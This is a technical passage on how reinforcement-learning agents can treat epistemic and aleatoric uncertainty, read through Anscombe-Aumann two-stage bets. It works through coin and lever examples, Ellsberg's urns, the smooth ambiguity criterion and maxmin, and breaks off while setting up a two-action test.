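# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement-learning agents as a two-stage decision

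## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and what is a two-stage bet?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's future is uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, and data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the agent knew its environment perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with arcade games. A designer who builds an agent to play any game on a console has epistemic uncertainty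 about which game's rules it will face. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the shape of the next piece is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because it is random no matter how much the agent has learned.

Decision theorists formalized this distinction long before machine learning researchers needed it. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann described bets that resolve in two stages: a horse race, whose odds are a matter of opinion, and then the spin of a roulette wheel, whose odds anyone can work out. Lu and colleagues match epistemic uncertainty to the race and aleatoric uncertainty to the wheel. This raises the question of whether a learning agent treats a risk from the race differently from an equally large risk from the wheel. Asking this precisely requires some terms from both decision theory and machine learning.

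### The agent and its environment

The standard formal environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then pays a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

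G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Two runs of the same policy in the same environment will usually produce different returns because the transitions are random, so the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

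If the agent knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, finding that policy is a matter of computation (sometimes a great deal of it). Usually the agent does not know them. Let θ stand for a model, meaning one full specification of the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. A Bayesian agent holds a belief μ, a probability distribution over models, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

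μ(θ | data) ∝ μ(θ) · P(data | θ)

The agent updates its belief by multiplying each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the data, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the models that gave the data higher probability. The agent then predicts the next outcome by averaging the models' predictions using these weights, which gives the predictive distribution.

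### Two coins

Suppose the agent can bet on one toss of a coin, and the bet pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Let p be the coin's bias, meaning its chance of heads. The agent knows that coin A is fair, so p = 1/2. For coin B, the agent's belief about p is uniform from 0 to 1. Each coin is a simple decision problem in which the model θ is p.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use this pair in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to show that the predictive distribution doesn't distinguish full knowledge of a fair coin from complete ignorance about a coin's bias. The predictive chance of heads is 1/2 for coin A. For coin B, it is the average of p over the interval from 0 to 1, which is also 1/2.

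The variance of the payoff does not separate the coins either. A payoff that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), so both coins have total variance 1/4. What does separate them is where the variance comes from. The law of total variance splits the variance of any payoff X into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | θ)] + Var(E[X | θ])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(X | θ)], is the variance of the payoff under each model, averaged over the agent's belief. The epistemic part, Var(E[X | θ]), is the variance of the expected payoff across models, weighted by the same belief. For an outcome that either happens or does not, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reduces the two parts to E[p(1 − p)] and Var(p), where p is the probability that the outcome happens. Under a uniform belief, the average of p is 1/2 and the average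 of p² is 1/3, so coin B has an aleatoric part of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and an epistemic part of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

| | Predictive chance of heads | Total variance | Aleatoric part, E[p(1 − p)] | Epistemic part, Var(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Coin B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Two thirds of the variance is aleatoric even for coin B, about which the agent knows nothing, because most biases between 0 and 1 leave a single toss hard to predict. Learning the bias would therefore often not help much.

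Tossing coin A never changes its row, however many tosses there are. If coin B lands heads once, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the high biases, the predictive chance of heads rises to 2/3, and the epistemic part falls from 1/12 to 1/18. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the epistemic part is 1/412, and the agent can treat coin B like coin A for practical purposes. The aleatoric part can also change, because it is an average over the models that the agent still considers possible. Sale and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as a fixed but unknown quantity, and 1/6 is only the agent's first estimate of it. If the true bias of coin B is 0.9, the estimate will end up near 0.09.

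Many machine-learning papers measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits and splits in a similar way. A toss of coin B carries 1 bit of uncertainty, of which about 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman criticise variance because the uniform belief does not maximise it, although a uniform belief looks like the least informed one. For example, a third coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, has an epistemic variance of 1/4, three times that of coin B. For someone about to place a bet, though, this ranking seems right, because one look at the third coin would settle every future toss, and no amount of looking at coin B could do that.

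The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can depend on how we model the problem. A coin toss is the textbook case of pure chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the landing better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, not a property of the world. In reinforcement learning, that decision is the choice of models over which the agent spreads its belief. An agent whose models include the coin's bias but not thumb speed or air currents will always count the toss as aleatoric. So any claim about how an agent treats epistemic risk assumes a particular set of models, and a different set could move the line.

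### Lotteries and acts

The usual way to value a bet is by its expected utility. If a lottery pays prize xᵢ with known probability pᵢ, its expected utility is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where the utility function u assigns a number to each prize. The shape of u encodes the agent's attitude to risk. With u(x) = √x, for example, an even chance of 100 or nothing has expected utility 5, the same as a certain 25. An agent with this utility would therefore prefer a certain 30 to the lottery, even though the lottery pays 50 on average. If u is an increasing straight line, the agent ranks lotteries by their average prize alone.

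That formula needs known probabilities, which are rare outside casinos. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by starting from states and acts. A state specifies everything about the world that bears on the outcome. An act is something one can choose, defined formally as a function that assigns a prize to each state. In Savage's example, retold in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, someone making an omelette has five eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Cracking the sixth egg straight into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette in one state and a ruined one in the other. Cracking it into a separate dish protects the omelette in both states but leaves an extra dish to wash. Savage listed consistency conditions on a person's preferences among such acts and proved that anyone who meets them behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with a personal, or subjective, probability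 for each event. According to *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1997), the conditions are appealing, but the analysis is complex and needs a rich supply of states and acts.

Anscombe and Aumann simplified matters by adding a roulette wheel, whose odds are known. In their framework, an act assigns each state a lottery instead of a prize. They called the part of the bet that depends on the state a horse lottery and the part with known odds a roulette lottery. *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* illustrates this with a bettor at the races whose winnings are paid as a voucher for a roulette bet instead of cash.

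The wheel's objective odds also provide a way to measure subjective probability. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, regard this as one of the paper's two main ideas. Suppose one ticket pays a prize if a certain horse wins, and another pays the same prize if the wheel stops in a region with probability q. Your subjective probability that the horse wins is the value of q at which you have no preference between the tickets.

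For this to work in general, preferences must satisfy some assumptions, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) set out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. The person uses expected utility to rank roulette lotteries, and also to rank roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries. Replacing the lottery attached to one horse with a better lottery never makes the whole act worse. The last assumption, called reversal of order, is that it makes no difference whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

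From these assumptions follow a utility function u (unique apart from the choice of zero and unit) and exactly one probability distribution μ over the states. The value of an act f is

V(f) = Σₛ μ(s) · [ Σₓ f(s)(x) · u(x) ]

where f(s)(x) is the probability of prize x under the lottery for state s. The bracket is an average over the wheel, and the outer sum is an average over the race, so the value of an act is an average of averages. Say an act gives a 0.9 chance of the prize if horse 1 wins and a 0.2 chance if horse 2 wins, and the punter gives horse 1 a probability of 0.6. With the prize worth 1 and no prize worth 0, the act is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

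Coin B fits this framework. The "race" settles the bias p, and then a wheel with chance p of heads settles the toss. One could also force the coin into Savage's format, with states such as "the bias is 0.3 and the coin lands heads". *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) sets up both versions for draws from an urn of unknown composition. Savage's version assigns a prize to each state without marking which part of the uncertainty is ignorance and which is chance. Anscombe and Aumann's acts record this distinction, so they are useful for comparing the two kinds of risk.

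### Reduction, and why the coins tie

The act with the two horses was worth 0.62, and so is a plain lottery with a 62% chance of the prize. Treating the two as equal is called reduction. It means multiplying the probabilities along each path, adding the results for each prize, and then treating the bet as if it had only one stage. Machina and Siniscalchi list reduction as a separate axiom for bets with known odds at both stages, one that a decision maker may or may not obey. Sarin and Wakker use a broader principle, that two gambles are equally good whenever each prize has the same probability under both.

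An agent that values acts by Anscombe and Aumann's formula always reduces them, because the order of the two sums does not matter:

Σₛ μ(s) Σₓ f(s)(x) u(x) = Σₓ [ Σₛ μ(s) f(s)(x) ] u(x)

The bracket on the right is the predictive probability of prize x. Two acts with the same predictive distribution therefore have the same value, however their uncertainty is split between race and wheel. Coin A attaches an even-odds lottery to every state and is worth ½u(1) + ½u(0). Coin B is worth the average of p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0) over all biases, which is also ½u(1) + ½u(0). The two values stay equal if the agent becomes more risk-averse, because a change in u alters both by the same amount. An agent with this belief that pays extra for coin A must be using a different formula. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

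The tie holds for a single bet. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue more generally that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when an agent must decide now. They reply that the agent can often wait, or act to learn more. The source also matters when a bet depends on more than one toss. If a bet pays only when the coin lands heads twice in a row, the chance of winning is 1/4 with coin A and 1/3, the average of p², with coin B. Coin B's chance is higher because the same unknown bias governs both tosses, so a head on the first makes a head on the second more likely. Machina and Siniscalchi find a version of this point in John Maynard Keynes's 1921 example of an urn whose mix of colours is unknown.

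Reduction still holds here. The agent multiplies out the probabilities as before, and the totals differ. But the epistemic share of the variance grows quickly with the number of tosses. If coin B pays 1 for every head in n tosses, the aleatoric part of the variance is n/6 and the epistemic part is n²/12. The two parts are equal at two tosses, and at ten the epistemic part is five times as large. Running a policy for a long episode in one unknown environment is much more like ten tosses than one.

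## How can a policy be read as a two-stage bet?

Running a policy for one episode in an unknown environment has the structure of an Anscombe-Aumann act. The states of the world are the models θ that the agent considers possible, and the prizes are returns. A policy π is the act that assigns to each θ the probability distribution of the return G when the agent follows π in θ. The outcome of the horse race corresponds to which model is true, and everything that remains random within that model, such as where a transition leads, corresponds to a single spin of the roulette wheel.

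Suppose an episode has ten rounds, with no discounting. In each round the agent pulls a left or a right lever, which pays either 1 or 0. One lever pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but the agent does not know which is which. The left lever is the better one in θ₁ and the right lever in θ₂, and the agent gives each model a probability of 1/2. The policy "always pull left" then has an expected return of 8 in θ₁ and 2 in θ₂. If utility is a straight line, the policy is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. In general,

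V(π) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · E[u(G) | θ, π]

This is Anscombe and Aumann's average of averages, with models in place of horses. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) starts from the risk-neutral version, in which the agent averages the policy's expected return over its belief about models. Lu and colleagues treat the environment as a random variable and define a policy's value as its expected return given the environment, so the value of "always pull left" is uncertain and is either 8 or 2. They attribute the belief to the agent's designer, which is sensible because many agents don't store anything like μ.

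The mapping assumes, among other things, that the decision maker is indifferent between actions that give the same distribution of consequences in every state. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) call this consequentialism in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, and show how to turn ordinary actions into acts when it holds. For example, pulling the left arm five times and then the right arm five times is the same act as doing it in the opposite order, because the two policies have the same distribution of returns in each model. If the designer cares about the order, the reward has to reflect that.

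The mapping also assumes a single race, so the true model stays the same throughout the episode. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a different setup, in which new transition probabilities are drawn independently from the agent's current belief at every step. If the levers worked like this, "always pull left" would still return 5 on average, but the variance of the return would be 2.5 instead of 10.6, because good and bad draws would tend to cancel out over ten rounds instead of one draw affecting all ten.

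Finally, most acts do not correspond to any policy. For example, no policy earns 10 for certain in θ₁. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem concerns preferences over all acts, including ones that nobody could offer. Battigalli and colleagues distinguish the actions a person can conceive of from those that are feasible, and show that conceiving of simple bets on events is enough to determine a unique belief. With ten states and ten prizes, there are about 46,000 such bets, compared with ten billion acts. An agent's policies may not include even these bets. If a risk-neutral agent prefers "always left" to "always right", an observer learns only that μ(θ₁) is at least 1/2. A designer who writes μ into the program doesn't need to infer it from the agent's preferences.

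### Where does the agent's own randomness go?

Lu and colleagues name a third source of uncertainty, algorithmic uncertainty, which comes from random numbers that the agent generates itself. Their first example is DQN (deep Q-network), which uses a neural network to estimate the expected return of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks an action at random to explore. Their second example, ensemble-DQN, trains several such networks on randomly perturbed versions of the same data. Every so often, it picks one of the networks at random and follows its estimates for a while.

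The original Anscombe-Aumann setting can represent this third source. Battigalli and colleagues explain that economists now usually use the name "Anscombe-Aumann framework" for a simplified version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. The 1963 paper had an additional layer of roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries. A complete bet therefore consists of a roulette wheel, a horse race and a second wheel. For a learning agent, the first wheel determines the deterministic policy, the race determines the model, and the second wheel determines the return.

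Most randomised policies make a new random draw at each step rather than one at the start. For finite problems this makes no difference, because a version of Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem applies, as Battigalli and colleagues note. Roughly, an agent that remembers its history could make all its random draws in advance and then follow the deterministic policy they imply.

Placing the agent's draw before or after the race can change the policy's value. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before the first round, then pulls left ten times on heads or right ten times on tails. With the toss after the race, the expected return is 5 in both models. With the toss before the race, each side of the coin gives a bet with an expected return of 8 in one model and 2 in the other. A risk-neutral agent that maximises expected utility values the policy at 5 either way. But an agent that judges each bet by its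 worst model would value it at 5 with the toss after the race and at 2 with the toss before it.

Economists have argued about this since 1961, when Howard Raiffa criticised people who avoid bets on urns of unknown composition. He pointed out that tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that it is equally natural to evaluate the bet separately for heads and for tails, which leaves the uncertainty about the urn. He uses a number δ between 0 and 1 to represent how strongly a person believes that randomising removes this uncertainty. For a worst-case agent choosing between the levers, the coin-toss policy would be worth 5δ + 2(1 − δ).

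Saito thinks evaluating each side of the coin separately makes more sense if the colour of the ball is still open when the coin lands. In reinforcement learning, the true model is normally fixed before the agent draws anything, which favours putting the draw after the race. The formula for V(π) also uses this order, since the expectation given θ and π averages over the policy's own randomness. Saito also worries that people may not stick to the result of their toss. This is less of a concern for a program that draws a policy once and runs it, but it could matter for one that replans after the draw.

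### States as outcomes

Much of the economic literature on ambiguity sets up the problem differently. In *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) and *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002), a state is an outcome of chance, such as the colour of a ball. As in Savage's framework, an act assigns a prize to each state. A model is a probability distribution over states.

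To describe the levers in this way, a state has to determine what every policy would earn. We can use a table with twenty entries that shows, for each lever and each round, whether a pull would pay. There are 2²⁰ such tables, or about a million, and a deterministic policy has a definite return G(π, s) in each table s. Under θ₁, each left entry is 1 with probability 0.8 and each right entry is 1 with probability 0.2. Under θ₂ it is the other way round. The value of the policy is then

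V(π) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · [ Σₛ P(s | θ) · u(G(π, s)) ]

If we group the tables in which π earns the same return, the bracket becomes E[u(G) | θ, π], so the two mappings give the same value. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) has a general version of this result. It considers payoffs that depend on both the state of the world and a separate chance outcome. If we treat two payoffs as the same when they have the same distribution in every state, the payoffs match Anscombe-Aumann acts one to one.

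A state can also include both the model and the chance outcome. Marinacci does this for a central bank choosing an inflation target. His states contain both the random shocks to the economy and the coefficients that determine how unemployment responds to policy. If the bank knows how the shocks are distributed, it averages over shocks for each set of coefficients and then over coefficients.

The choice of mapping affects what counts as an ordinary bet. If θ is a state, a bet on θ is an ordinary act. If states are tables of outcomes, acts cannot depend on θ directly, so Klibanoff and colleagues introduce "second-order acts", whose payoffs depend on which distribution is correct. Treating θ as the state is usually more convenient for reinforcement learning, because programs can store models more easily than they can list everything that might have happened.

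### How much of the bet does an agent represent?

An agent with a complete picture of the bet would have a belief over models and a distribution of returns for each model. DQN has neither, because it stores a single estimate of the expected return for each action. Four families of agents represent more than this:

| Family | What it represents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive | The belief μ and the lottery under every model | Nothing in principle, though exact computation is rarely feasible |
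| Ensemble | A few samples of θ, or of the value estimates that different models would imply | Possibilities that no sample covers, and often the spread of returns within a model |
| Distributional | The lottery over returns under one model | The race between models |
| Robust | A set of models θ, without weights | The belief μ, and usually the spread of returns within a model |

An agent can have both stages available without treating them differently. A Bayes-adaptive agent includes its current belief in the state it plans from, so it has everything it needs to tell them apart. But most research on these agents aims for the highest expected return, according to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

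The gaps in the table can matter in practice. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) criticises the robust approach because it ignores the risk of a poor outcome in any one run. With the levers, a standard robust agent would evaluate the coin-toss policy by its expected returns, 5 in θ₁ and 5 in θ₂. By that measure, the policy looks safe, even though most runs end near 2 or near 8.

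Some agents belong to more than one family. *SENTINEL* (2021) combines an ensemble with distributional learning, so it approximates both the race and the wheel. It then applies one risk measure to the randomness within each model and another to the uncertainty across models. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a similar nested objective. It scores a policy under each model and then applies a risk measure to the scores, weighting each score by the agent's belief in that model.

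### Policies that learn during the episode

The policy "always pull left" ignores what happens during the episode, but other policies respond to what the agent observes. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis call these policies adaptive. They note that finding the best one is generally intractable because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the problem. An adaptive policy is still an act, since it has a distribution of returns in each model. But this distribution already includes the effects of learning, so the race and the wheel are harder to separate.

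Suppose the agent pulls the left lever once. If it pays, the agent stays with it for the other nine rounds. Otherwise, the agent switches to the right lever. In θ₁, the first pull pays with probability 0.8, in which case the agent expects a total of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. If the first pull fails, the agent moves to the worse lever and expects 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. The expected return in θ₁ is therefore 0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 6.92. The same calculation for θ₂ gives 6.32.

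| Policy | Expected return in θ₁ | Expected return in θ₂ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 8 | 2 | 1.60 | 9.00 | 10.60 |
| Toss a coin, then stay with one lever | 5 | 5 | 10.60 | 0 | 10.60 |
| Try left, switch if it fails | 6.92 | 6.32 | 6.27 | 0.09 | 6.36 |

Letting the policy depend on one observation reduces the epistemic variance from 9 to 0.09. The aleatoric variance rises from 1.6 to 6.27 because the main danger is now a misleading first pull, which is bad luck within a model. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes learning as reducing ambiguity to risk, meaning that the agent's uncertainty about the model shrinks as data come in. In the lever example, this shift already appears when the agent evaluates the policy before the first pull.

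The coin toss converts all of the epistemic variance into aleatoric variance, but only if we place the toss after the race. It doesn't use any data, so the total variance stays the same and the average return is still 5. The adaptive policy has a lower total variance and an average return of 6.62.

How much of a policy's risk is epistemic therefore depends on how the policy uses observations and where we draw the boundaries of an episode, as well as on the environment and the agent's belief. One of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's algorithms commits to a policy for a full episode and updates its belief only afterwards. If it faced the levers in ten one-round episodes, it would choose ten separate acts and revise its belief between them, whereas the adaptive policy does the same kind of learning within a single act.

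### A race with no announced winner

In Anscombe and Aumann's story, someone has to find out which horse won, because the winner determines which wheel to spin. A reinforcement-learning environment can produce rewards from the true model without anyone learning which model that is. The agent therefore receives its return even though there may be no way to settle a bet on θ itself.

This makes it harder to say what the weights μ(θ) mean, because Anscombe and Aumann define subjective probabilities through preferences between bets. The weights are still enough to calculate V(π). Marinacci accepts that models are generally unobservable, so direct bets on them can only be hypothetical. Klibanoff and colleagues respond to the same concern by replacing "this distribution is the right one" with an event that people can check. For example, if a manager has consulted several experts, the event might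 be that a certain expert is the best informed.

Some learning problems include events like this. An agent that will play one of a known list of arcade games can identify the game by looking at the console. The problem is much harder for a robot that might have to work in any physical setting. Lu and colleagues point out that the number of possible environments then becomes unmanageable, and no simple check would reveal which one the robot is in.

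Bets on observable outcomes can sometimes replace bets on θ. If a risk-neutral agent would pay exactly 0.62 for a ticket that pays 1 when the next left pull succeeds, it must give θ₁ a probability of 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. According to Marinacci, we can recover the whole belief this way if the models are linearly independent, meaning that no model's distribution over outcomes is a weighted combination of the others'.

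A third model, θ₃, in which both levers pay half the time, would break this condition for single pulls. An agent certain of θ₃ would pay 0.5 for the ticket, and so would an agent evenly split between θ₁ and θ₂. A ticket that pays only if two left pulls in a row succeed would distinguish the two agents, since it is worth 0.25 to the first and 0.34 to the second. Longer sequences can separate more models, but no bet on observations can separate models that give identical probabilities to everything the agent could observe, whatever it does. If the observations include the rewards, every policy has the same distribution of returns in each of these models, so the agent loses nothing by treating them as one.

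## How could an agent treat the two risks differently, and how would one tell?

In 1961, two years before Anscombe and Aumann's paper, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. Urn I holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. Urn II also holds 100 balls, all black or white, but you don't know how many of each. You pick an urn and a colour, draw one ball, and win 1 if the colour matches. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn I. Marinacci calls the experimental evidence for this pattern overwhelming.

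No single belief about urn II can explain why someone would prefer to bet on urn I for both colours. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn I than from urn II must think black has less than an even chance in urn II. The same reasoning applies to white. The two chances would then add up to less than 1, but they must add up to 1 because every ball is either black or white.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or green in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but they also tend to prefer a bet on "green or black" to a bet on "red or black". The second choice differs from the first only in that black wins under both options, yet the preference flips. This violates the sure-thing principle, a condition of Savage's theory, which implies that a prize common to both options should not affect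 the choice. Klibanoff and colleagues trace the flip to what people know about the odds. In both choices, the preferred bet is the one with known odds. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of "green or black" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of "red or black" could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

An agent that values acts by Anscombe and Aumann's formula can't behave like this. To get Ellsberg's pattern, we have to change the formula.

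### The smooth ambiguity criterion

Expected utility takes an average over the wheel and then an average over the race. Klibanoff and colleagues keep both averages but insert a function φ between them:

V(π) = ∫ φ( E[u(G) | θ, π] ) dμ(θ)

The agent computes the policy's expected utility in each model, applies φ to each expected utility, and averages the results, weighted by its belief μ. If φ is a straight line, this ranks policies exactly as expected utility does, and the agent is ambiguity-neutral. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as it rises, the agent is ambiguity-averse, because a bad model lowers the value by more than an equally good model raises it. If φ is convex, the agent is ambiguity-seeking.

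Suppose u is linear and φ(x) = √x. Coin A has an expected payoff of 1/2 in every model, so its value is √(1/2). The value of coin B is the average of √p over all biases, which is 2/3. Squaring these values converts them back into money, so the agent would pay 0.5 for a bet on coin A but only 0.444 for a bet on coin B. It would also pay 0.444 to bet on tails with coin B, which reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. With φ(x) = x², the agent would pay 0.577 for either side of coin B.

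The same φ applies to the levers from the previous section. "Always pull left" has an expected return of 8 in one model and 2 in the other. An agent with φ(x) = √x values it at 4.5 instead of 5. The agent values the policy that switches levers after a failed first pull only slightly less, at 6.617 instead of 6.62, because that policy's expected return hardly depends on the model.

Marinacci gives another way to read φ, using two utility functions, u and v. For each model, the agent uses u to find the guaranteed amount of money it values as much as the policy's lottery. It then treats these amounts as the prizes of a bet on the race and uses v to evaluate that bet. The function φ applies the inverse of u and then v, so it is concave when v is more concave than u. Ambiguity aversion therefore means disliking risk about which model is true more than risk within each model. An agent with u(x)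 = v(x) = √x dislikes both kinds of risk equally, so it is ambiguity-neutral.

How far can the aversion go? One convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−κx), where a larger κ means more aversion. With a linear u, the value of "always pull left" falls from 5 to 4.56 when κ = 0.1, to 2.69 when κ = 1, and to 2.07 when κ = 10. It approaches 2, which is the policy's expected return in the worse model. Marinacci shows that this happens generally when the number of models is finite. As κ goes to infinity, the criterion becomes

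V(π) = min over θ of E[u(G) | θ, π]

where the minimum covers every model to which μ gives a positive probability. This is the maxmin criterion, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed for sets of beliefs in 1989. Standard robust reinforcement-learning agents use it with expected returns.

In the limit, the agent's belief only determines which models are in the set, so a model with a probability of one in a million counts as much as any other. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that the maxmin formula also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because an agent that uses a larger set of models than another may know less or may just be more cautious. The smooth criterion represents knowledge with μ and attitude with φ, so in principle a designer can change one without changing the other.

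### Randomising before or after the race

Anscombe and Aumann's assumptions imply expected utility, so an agent with a curved φ must violate at least one of them. In 2009, Kyoungwon Seo showed that the violation can be limited to reversal of order, the assumption that it makes no difference whether a wheel spins before or after the race. He kept the original three-layer setup of a wheel, a race and a second wheel, and derived the smooth criterion, which he called second-order subjective expected utility, without assuming reversal of order. Ordinary expected utility holds exactly when the second-order form and reversal of order both hold.

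Two bets on Ellsberg's urn II show why the timing of a coin toss can matter to an ambiguity-averse agent. Bet f pays 1 if the ball drawn is black, bet g pays 1 if it is white, and a fair coin decides which bet the agent gets. If the coin is tossed after the draw, the agent has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture's value is φ(1/2). If the coin is tossed before the draw, the agent ends up holding either f or g, and both depend on the unknown contents, so the mixture's value is the average of V(f) and V(g). With φ(x) = √x and a uniform belief about the share of black balls, the first mixture is worth a sure payment of 0.5 and the second is worth 0.444, so the agent prefers the later toss.

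Reversal of order requires these two values to be equal for every pair of acts, including acts that don't depend on the race. If two such acts are ordinary lotteries with expected utilities a and b, mixing them after the race gives φ(½a + ½b), and mixing them before it gives ½φ(a) + ½φ(b). These are equal for all a and b only if φ is a straight line.

This last step also has an awkward consequence in Seo's model, where an agent can value the same known odds differently depending on which wheel decides the bet. Let a be a sure win and b a sure loss, so that all the odds are known. With φ(x) = √x, the agent would pay 0.5 for a 50% chance of winning on the second wheel, but only 0.25 for the same chance if the first wheel decides between a and b. In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) concludes that, in general, an agent in Seo's model can be ambiguity-averse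 only if it fails to reduce two-stage lotteries with known odds to single-stage ones. He considers this failure arguably a mistake, and finds ambiguity aversion at least plausible as a standard for good decisions.

### Putting a number on the difference

For small bets, a simple formula shows how much extra an agent charges for epistemic risk. The starting point is a classic approximation due to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. It says that a bet is worth roughly its mean minus λ/2 times its variance, where λ = −u″/u′ measures the curvature of u. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, derive the equivalent for the smooth criterion:

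value ≈ E[X] − (λ/2) · Var(X) − (κ/2) · Var(E[X | θ])

Here κ is the curvature of v minus the curvature of u. The last term penalises the variance of the models' means, which is the epistemic part of the variance. If we split the total variance into its two parts, the formula becomes

value ≈ E[X] − (λ/2) · E[Var(X | θ)] − ((λ + κ)/2) · Var(E[X | θ])

An agent treats the two risks differently when κ is not 0. An ordinary risk-averse agent, with λ above 0 and κ equal to 0, penalises epistemic variance at the same rate as aleatoric variance. So an agent that avoids policies with high epistemic variance may have no special attitude to epistemic risk.

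For a single bet, both coins have a mean of 1/2 and a total variance of 1/4, so coin A is worth about 1/2 − λ/8. The epistemic part of coin B's variance is 1/12, so coin B is worth κ/24 less than coin A. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, all the variance is epistemic, so the discount is κ/8.

The three lever policies show how the two penalties can pull apart:

| Policy | Approximate value |
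|---|---|
| Always pull left | 5 − 5.30λ − 4.50κ |
| Toss a coin, then stay with one lever | 5 − 5.30λ |
| Try left, switch if it fails | 6.62 − 3.18λ − 0.045κ |

Increasing λ never changes how the agent compares the first two policies, but increasing κ does if, as in the previous section, the coin toss comes after the race.

The approximation is accurate when κ multiplied by the size of the bet is small. With a linear u, φ(x) = −e^(−κx) and κ = 1, the exact value of coin B is 0.4587, and the formula gives 0.4583. With κ = 10, the exact value is 0.23, and the formula gives 0.08. Above κ = 12, the formula gives coin B a negative value even though the bet can't lose money. The levers are a bigger bet, so the formula becomes inaccurate at a smaller κ. For "always pull left", it gives 4.55 when κ = 0.1, close to the exact 4.56, but when κ = 1 it gives 0.5, and the exact value is 2.69. Marinacci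 notes that the approximation is exact when u and v are both exponential, the payoff is normally distributed with a known variance, and the belief about its mean is also normal.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and MacKay, 2026) applies this criterion to an investor who does not know the average growth rates of the available assets. The paper weights the variance of the models' means more heavily than the variance within each model. Maccheroni and colleagues had solved only a one-shot version, whereas Bäuerle and MacKay let the investor learn from prices and adjust. In general, their ambiguity-averse investors put less money into the risky assets.

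### A test with two actions

Suppose there are two equally likely models. Action E returns 0 in one model and 10 in the other. Action C returns 0 or 10 with equal probability in both models. All the uncertainty about E is epistemic, and all the uncertainty about C is aleatoric. Both actions have the same predictive distribution, an even chance of 0 or 10.

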